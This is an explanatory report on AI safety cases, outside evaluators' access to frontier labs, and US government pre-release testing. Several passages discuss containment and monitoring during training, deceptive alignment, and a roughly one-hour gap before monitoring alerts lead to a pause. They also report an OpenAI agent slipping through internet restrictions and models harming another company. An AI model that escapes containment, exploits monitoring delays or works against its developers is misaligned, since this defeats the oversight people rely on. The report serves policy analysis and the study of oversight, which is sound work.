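This is a better argument against writing safety cases confidently than against writing them at all. If Alder's developer doesn't know how to describe the conditions in which people will use the model, it is better for the safety case to make that obvious. But a long, orderly document can hide the problem, which is why some safety researchers say the method gives a false sense of assurance.

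The developer also has a strong interest in the conclusion, since it usually wants to release the model, and it chooses the claims and gathers the evidence. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases make developers reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. One proposed remedy is a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous and which reviewers would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, but also note that risk cases were originally designed to replace safety cases, so their rejection is only weak evidence about how well the two would work together.

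Unknown hazards are harder to address because developers can't list a danger nobody has thought of. The problem is worse if developers don't look systematically, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A developer can partly compensate with protections that don't depend on predicting the danger, such as releasing the model gradually and keeping the ability to withdraw it. It can also commit to reopening the safety case whenever something surprising happens.

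### What AI developers left out

Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York compared safety cases for AI with those in established safety engineering. They conclude that AI researchers have borrowed the name and the basic idea but left out much of what makes the method work.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is about timing. In safety engineering, work on a safety case starts when development starts and continues until the system goes out of use. AI researchers have mostly written about a single decision, whether to deploy a finished model, and have relied heavily on tests of that model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where engineers have confidence in an engine because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence.

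They also found that a template by researchers at AISI links evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. Alder's developer would make the same mistake if it wrote "Alder is safe" and cited the 3 successes among 200 novices. A reader could not see the assumption about copied jailbreaks.

Without these elements, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that staff produce to approve a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues think this may have led Bowen and colleagues to believe that developers can stop testing once they have one convincing safety case. They reply that in established practice, evaluation continues after release.

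Their remedy is to build the safety case on a full risk management process. The developer identifies hazards, assesses and controls the risk from each, decides how much risk is acceptable, documents this and keeps monitoring. They illustrate the approach with weapons-related abilities and with deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

Alder's developer would therefore have listed help with biological weapons as a hazard before training began. It might have removed some biology data from the training set, or recorded why it chose not to. It would also have considered whether the planned design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. The laboratory trial would then have tested whether those early decisions worked, instead of revealing the problem for the first time.

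Feakins and colleagues think a safe organisation probably matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand, so they also disagree with a suggestion that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. Robinson made a similar criticism when he left OpenAI, arguing that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear engineering or aviation (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

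Starting AI safety cases earlier would improve them, but probably by less than in aerospace. Engineers understand fairly well how changing a part affects the chance that an engine fails. AI developers know much less about how a change in training data affects what a model will do, so a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Why a check at release comes too late

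In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that merely possessing powerful AI or using it internally can endanger people who have never heard of it. Cars, by contrast, mainly endanger people once they are on the road, so car makers can wait until a design is nearly finished to run crash tests.

METR gave several examples of dangers. Criminals or a hostile state could steal the model's weights. An employee could misuse the model in secret. The model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training, and might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers. Theft is particularly hard to undo. A company can stop misuse by customers by closing the public service, but the weights are still worth stealing even if nobody is using the model.

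Alder's safety case would provide almost no reassurance about these dangers. Its 4.3% figure comes from people attacking the public service's filters, which wouldn't apply to a stolen model run elsewhere. Before internal use, the company would need a different top claim, such as "No employee or outsider can use Alder to cause serious harm before its release, and Alder can't cause such harm by acting on its own." The evidence would come mostly from security tests, access records and monitoring.

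METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary, but it also wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and secure the weights of existing models before building more powerful ones. Developers should also disclose how they decide when to train larger models, according to METR. It compares these measures to the rules for dangerous pathogens, which require strong security long before anyone uses the research.

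Company policies have moved only partly in this direction. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The company's Frontier Governance Framework covers models in internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. Anthropic's 2025 policy went further on one danger, models pursuing misaligned goals. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies, the policy called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from such models and explains how the company has reduced them.

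The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 made the gap obvious, because models that OpenAI was still testing harmed another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not directly answer when reporters asked whether those models had reached the Critical level. A safety case written before the tests would at least have recorded what the company believed about the models and why it considered the tests safe to run.

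### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases during training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for attempts that a grader scores highly. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposed guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

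The team running the training has to make an argument about each of these subjects:

- **Alignment.** The training isn't teaching the model bad habits. The team reviews its tasks and adjusts its graders so that cheating doesn't earn rewards. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests, and sets thresholds that would block further progress.
- **Containment.** The model can't get out of its test environment. The team has saved versions of models from frontier training runs attack that environment to find weaknesses, and it stores records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
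- **Monitoring.** The company would catch known kinds of misbehaviour quickly, even at the cost of some false alarms. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run, according to 卜 in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

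On paper, this gives OpenAI's safety staff more power over training than over release. The Safety Advisory Group can only advise against releasing a model, but the head of safety could single-handedly stop a training run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that one layer of management isn't the only one to hold it.

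According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the guidelines also make the senior leaders in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and incident response, and count both in their performance reviews. This could encourage leaders to take safety seriously early, but it could also tempt them to play down incidents, which makes the dissent and the unalterable records more important.

Some of the proposal resembles the whole-life approach that Feakins and colleagues want. For example, developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models, so that they can undo its influence. But thezvi worries about relying on a list of known risks, and doubts that even all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants any attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if the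 company blocks it. That would be a useful change, because a failed escape attempt is still evidence of the model's aims.

In November, OpenAI said it had added safety cases to its process. Apollo Research, one of its outside assessors, is checking the kinds of claims such a case would contain. These include claims that training didn't reward models for working against their developers and that any reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

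OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared standards under which companies would prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability level. For the first level, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

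### Arguing from thin early evidence

The earlier a company has to make its case, the less it knows about the model. Before training starts, nobody can run a laboratory trial or ask red-teamers to attack the safeguards. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, wants companies to tell governments, and where possible the public, what they expect a training run to produce, but accepts that perfect prediction is impossible and that training can bring surprises. OpenAI says that a model's alignment is less certain during training than later.

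A company can partly get around this by making a narrower claim. To continue training Alder, its developer only needs to show that the model can't do serious damage from inside its test environment, not that it would be safe for public use. Staff can test that environment before the new model exists by having the company's strongest current models try to break out. OpenAI follows this reasoning. It relies more heavily on containment and monitoring during training, and it now believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

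Belfield's proposal would also make early claims easier to check. A company would state in advance how much computing power it plans to use, what abilities it expects and which thresholds the model might approach. It would also say who will test the model and how long they will have. Outsiders could check whether these statements are consistent, and ask a company to explain why it predicts a modest model from a huge training run. After training, they could compare the forecast with the actual model. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Belfield suggests giving certain details only to trusted bodies such as the company's home government.

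Smaller training runs can provide evidence too. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller ones to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But a larger run may produce abilities that the smaller ones didn't.

Monitoring arguments also depend on how fast a model can act. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. If the alert is about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the concern arises, even if OpenAI meets both time limits. A safety case that relies on this monitoring has to explain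 why an hour isn't long enough to cause serious harm.

A containment argument can also fail suddenly. In September 2026, about a week before OpenAI published its guidelines, one of its agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. From that moment, any claim that the agent couldn't reach the internet would have been false, however much evidence had supported it.

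For this reason, an early safety case needs to state when it stops applying. Suppose Alder's test environment has contained models that solve up to 40% of a set of practice escape tasks, and the company forecasts that Alder will reach 30% halfway through training. If Alder reaches 45% instead, the company has no evidence that the environment can contain it. The company should pause the run, attack the environment with the stronger model under tighter restrictions, and continue only if it can again argue that the environment can contain Alder.

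## Outside evaluators and what they may publish

Alder's developer chose the escape tasks, made the forecast and would decide whether the model had exceeded it. If careless testing produced a score of 35% when a better test would have given 45%, training would continue and nobody outside the company would know. An outside evaluator might catch the mistake, but would need enough access and time to repeat the test, and some way to make the company take notice.

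Companies have worked with outside testers for years. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it arranged outside tests of GPT-5 in areas such as laboratory planning, deception and cyberattacks. But evaluators could often only send the model questions and read its answers, and they seldom had much time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

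### What an outside check needs

The weakest part of Alder's safety case is the claim that novices can't copy a working jailbreak from somebody else. To check it, outside evaluators need access to the protected model, records of how quickly the company closed earlier jailbreaks, and the expertise to tell usable laboratory instructions from convincing nonsense. If developing and testing an attack takes three weeks and the company needs another week to check the report for confidential details, the evaluators must start at least four weeks before release.

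Even if outside evaluators find a jailbreak that anyone could copy, the finding may not affect the release if they report it only to the team that built the safeguards. It is more likely to have an effect if someone with the authority to delay the release has to respond, or if the evaluators can publish the finding in time for customers and regulators to object.

Outside evaluators also have to be independent enough to report bad news. Anthropic's standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence is hard to achieve, since anyone who works inside a company depends on it for access.

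### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for tests of dangerous abilities. Each level adds to the one before.

| Level | What evaluators get | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can question the model and read its reasoning, with refusals and filters removed if they wish. The company tells them basic facts about its training, safeguards and internal tests. | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
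| AL2 | They can also retrain the model on their own examples, see the probabilities behind its answers and see how the filters respond. The company describes its test methods in detail. | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of where its safeguards fail |
| AL3 | They can also examine and alter the model's internal workings. The company shares its full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. | Probably the most accurate estimate of risk, including whether the model hides abilities and whether the company's own results hold up |

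The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and the third allows more.

An evaluator's level of access affects what it can claim. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Evaluators who see only the model's answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one at least once. With the probabilities available at AL2, they could calculate the chance of that answer directly. However, this works only for an answer they have already thought to look for, so they would still need good threat models.

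Better access can therefore change a decision by helping a test miss fewer dangerous models. In the earlier example, reducing the miss rate from 30% to 10% was enough to justify releasing a model without extra safeguards after it passed the test. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for models with large jumps in ability when the release decision depends on the results. They think leading companies could already offer AL2.

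Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to interpret the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that involves. They match AL1 to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, but accept that others could read the Code differently.

Giving evaluators deeper access has drawbacks. An evaluator who learns exactly how a filter fails could leak that knowledge, and one who works for several companies could carry technical secrets between them. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, recording what evaluators do and closing their accounts when the work ends. Longer tests also take up staff time and may delay a release, and the model may change before they finish.

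This scale mostly measures access to a model and its documentation. Evaluators who want to know how a company handles risk also need to talk to staff and read incident reports. The agreements of late 2026 differ most in whether they allow this.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, Reuters reported. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

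Anthropic said it could not veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Readers would then at least know that the two disagreed about a redaction.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute publicly.

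SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Starting with limits can make practical sense, since a company may not yet know whether it can trust a new evaluator with its secrets. But the approval rule applies when the public also knows least about the evaluator, and an evaluator hoping to move to a higher tier has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

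### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of November 16 divide the work among four organisations. A team of six from Apollo Research is working inside OpenAI for four months to check the safety-case claims about models working against their developers. Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests after training.

METR plans two assessments. In one, it will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to thezvi, METR can set its own priorities within that run. In the other, METR will test OpenAI's monitoring systems. The scope of that assessment was still under discussion when OpenAI announced the programme.

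Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It will use its tools to monitor training and help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it plans to publish some. This work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to an audit, and thezvi likens it to contract work.

OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed models, periods and questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), the company can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when providing it isn't technically feasible, but it has agreed not to withhold data simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can draw its own conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict which supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

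A separate rule covers what Apollo learns from conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule could prevent Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding or a rumour. But OpenAI also has the right to withhold information, and if it withholds the logs and refuses to attest to the engineer's account, Apollo can't publish what happened. Apollo could say that something was missing, but readers might not know whether the omission was trivial or alarming.

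| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication | Duration | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of an employee, except for customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Doesn't need approval; can publicly dispute redactions | Started in October 2026 | Can publish its objections but can't stop a release |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs approval | Length of the review | Can't stop a release |
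| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods, questions and staff | Two reports, with redactions it can explain; staff information needs attestation or independent proof | Four months | The board's safety committee can see full reports; can't stop a release |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | One training run in the first phase | As for Apollo |
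| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreed models, safety documents and researchers | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | Further work planned for 2027 | As for Apollo; it will also study how tests inform release decisions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals and training runs | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | Started in November 2026 | Can't stop a release |

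### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November terms fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

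Private conversations with employees are especially useful for finding problems that evaluators wouldn't know to ask about. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". An employee who thinks a test was badly designed may say so over lunch, but is less likely to if the company has to arrange the meeting.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessment teams. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these details concern the published terms, which readers can check.)

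OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving outsiders deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

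The critics seem right that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, since an employee wouldn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague or be limited to a fixed set of questions. But the agreements provide much more than the week of outside testing that came before Claude Sonnet 4.5. Similarly, thezvi calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He finds it more plausible that OpenAI has met its obligations under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that also calls for independent assessments.

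### The argument over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

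One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had become more flexible by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the right to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

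Those positions still allow a lot of disagreement, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. If a new training method makes a model much more capable but harder to monitor, the public has a strong interest in knowing that, and a competitor would like to know how the method works. A company could reasonably redact the details of the method, but it would be much harder to justify removing the statement that monitoring had become less reliable.

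RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which retells a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. A change in emphasis matters even when the conclusions stay the same, because many readers will remember only the first page. RBC-Ukraine also reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter demanding independent assessments, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

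The companies also discussed having their staff watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working for two companies at once. Observers might prevent leaks, but they would make it harder for employees to speak frankly. The ban would protect trade secrets, but it would shrink the pool of qualified people and prevent evaluators from directly comparing how competitors handle the same problem.

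METR made its own proposal on October 14, the day before Anthropic announced the employee-like access, calling for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's published terms allow METR to disclose and contest redactions, while OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo restrict private conversations much more.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

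Shortly before it finalised its agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. He said managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

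Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that, in an October 8 letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors.

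OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

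Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were fair. The researchers may have shared more than their letter acknowledges, or OpenAI may have applied a vague rule harshly to people who were causing trouble. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees now know that someone whose job included talking to METR was dismissed over sensitive information, and they don't know what he supposedly did wrong. Many would probably say less as a result. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell assessors and protecting anyone who follows it.

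### Companies that choose their assessors

A company that chooses its evaluators can avoid those most likely to embarrass it, or it can choose good ones and give them an easy question. Evaluators know this, and an organisation that has built its reputation and staff around access to a few companies may soften a conclusion without being asked.

Payment adds to the pressure. Infobae reports that OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire for their work but doesn't pay METR or Transluce, which may accept computing credits. Refusing payment removes one source of dependence, but an unpaid evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. thezvi notes that Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell, which suggests that it isn't simply trying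 to please a buyer.

Some evidence also suggests that an evaluator can criticise a company and keep its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI research and development and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One of its objections was that Anthropic relied on a survey of model use whose sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the highest level of access it had given any evaluator.

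That is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that companies punish every critic. But one example can't show what would happen if an evaluator's findings threatened a major release, since METR only criticized the quality of an argument and didn't force Anthropic to withdraw a product. Having several assessors helps a little, because a company would find it harder to influence all of them. It helps less if each examines a different subject, as at OpenAI, because then nobody checks anyone else's conclusions.

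### Small teams in large companies

Anthropic compared its arrangement with independent researchers to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that those banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. Six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and they have to design their own tests as well.

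If each of the six reads 50 records a day for 20 working days, the team will read 6,000. If the company has 60,000 relevant records and the team chooses at random, it has only a 10% chance of finding a problem that appears in only one record. If the problem appears in 20 records, the chance of finding at least one is about 88%. A small team can therefore be quite good at detecting a widespread habit and still miss a single serious incident. To find the incident, the team will probably need an employee to tell it where to look, which is another reason restrictions on conversations matter.

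The investigation of the Hugging Face incident showed the limits of relying on AI agents for analysis. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who is sceptical of safety cases, spent six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

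Small teams can still produce useful results when the question is narrow. From July 21 to August 11, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found several flaws, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

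The pilot also had unusually restrictive publication terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary more than two months after the work ended. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they expected future evaluations to be more open.

### Whether the reports have changed decisions

The pilot led OpenAI to repair its safeguards, but there is no public evidence that it changed whether or when the company released a model. Outside reports from 2026 have mostly examined a company's practices over several months, so they don't always correspond to a particular release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for instance, covered several developers' most capable internal models and was deliberately not tied to any product launch. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public facts.

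Three weeks after Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

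METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, though Anthropic had described narrower redactions in October. Readers can see METR's conclusions and know that much of the evidence is missing, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement. METR's May review was easier to evaluate because it explained why METR found the survey unconvincing, so others could consider whether they agreed. The redactions are especially limiting because, according to METR, much of the evidence it saw had more than one plausible interpretation.

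The November report does not appear to have changed any release decision, but it may still influence decisions indirectly. According to WXPR, a recent report on AI speeding up model development at Anthropic, evidently this one, raised concerns about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. But pressure from such concerns works slowly, and a company can release several models before it has any effect.

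Timing will probably also limit what the OpenAI agreements can do at first. Apollo's four months run until about March 2027, so a model released in January could reach customers before Apollo finishes its assessment. The board's Safety and Security Committee can read the full reports and talk directly to the assessors. Serious warnings can therefore reach people who can overrule the chief executive, although this access doesn't oblige the committee to respond.

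Neither company's arrangement lets an evaluator stop a release. If evaluators had that power, a company would have even more reason to choose lenient ones, and a private organisation that doesn't answer to the public would be making a decision that affects it. As a smaller change, each company could promise that, before it releases a model, a named executive will respond in writing to any serious unresolved finding and allow the evaluator to publish both the finding and the response. The executive could then no longer ignore the finding or later claim not to have received it.

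Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its safety test results to decide whether to release a model. If OpenAI gives it the test reports, the advice to leadership and the date of each decision, Transluce could check whether a bad result ever changed a release plan. With only the final documents, it would have much the same trouble checking this as outsiders do now.

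## Government testing before release

Transluce depends on OpenAI for the documents it wants to study, but a government could pass a law requiring a company to hand them over. Governments also know things that private evaluators don't, such as which attacks hostile states are attempting. So far, though, the United States and Britain have tested unreleased models mostly with the companies' permission.

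The US and UK AI safety institutes ran their first joint test in 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the US institute found that publicly known jailbreaks usually got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic released the model in October, but the public could not read about this weakness until the institutes published their findings about four weeks later, in November.

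By May 2026 the US institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and had voluntary testing agreements with five American developers, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the centre's staff could examine unreleased models with safeguards reduced or removed to assess national security risks. These are capability evaluations like Alder's, except that the testers don't work for the company. The agreements gave the centre no power to delay a release.

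### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration began considering a more formal review in spring 2026, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its ability to find software flaws. An early draft of the executive order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, though some industry officials wanted 14. President Trump rejected that draft. The order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

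The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design the process. It begins with a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had to develop the benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final determination. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be covered only if it was also good enough at hacking.

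A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and early access is meant to help them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power grids. The order sets no minimum time between this limited release and a public one.

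The order also states that the section does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Formally, a developer can refuse the review or release a model that did badly in it. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" and have no duty to publish them. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company couldn't use it to challenge its model's classification.

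Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Researchers and smaller companies can't find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently, and developers can't keep a safety margin below a threshold they don't know. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the kinds of ability it tests, how it scores them and how many models have crossed the threshold.

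### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Company representatives went to Washington the next day to review it. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to the AI Now Institute, the companies allowed to know the details included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

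The White House argued that parts of the process had to stay secret because the tests could contain classified information. Asked about the unclassified parts, a spokesperson said "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Advocacy groups including the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

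On September 1 the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to make them disclose the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

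Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the refusal, dated October 30. The government found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One was the seven-page framework, dated July 31. Another, which the government cited on legal authority, was a draft executive order from May. The other 28 were messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

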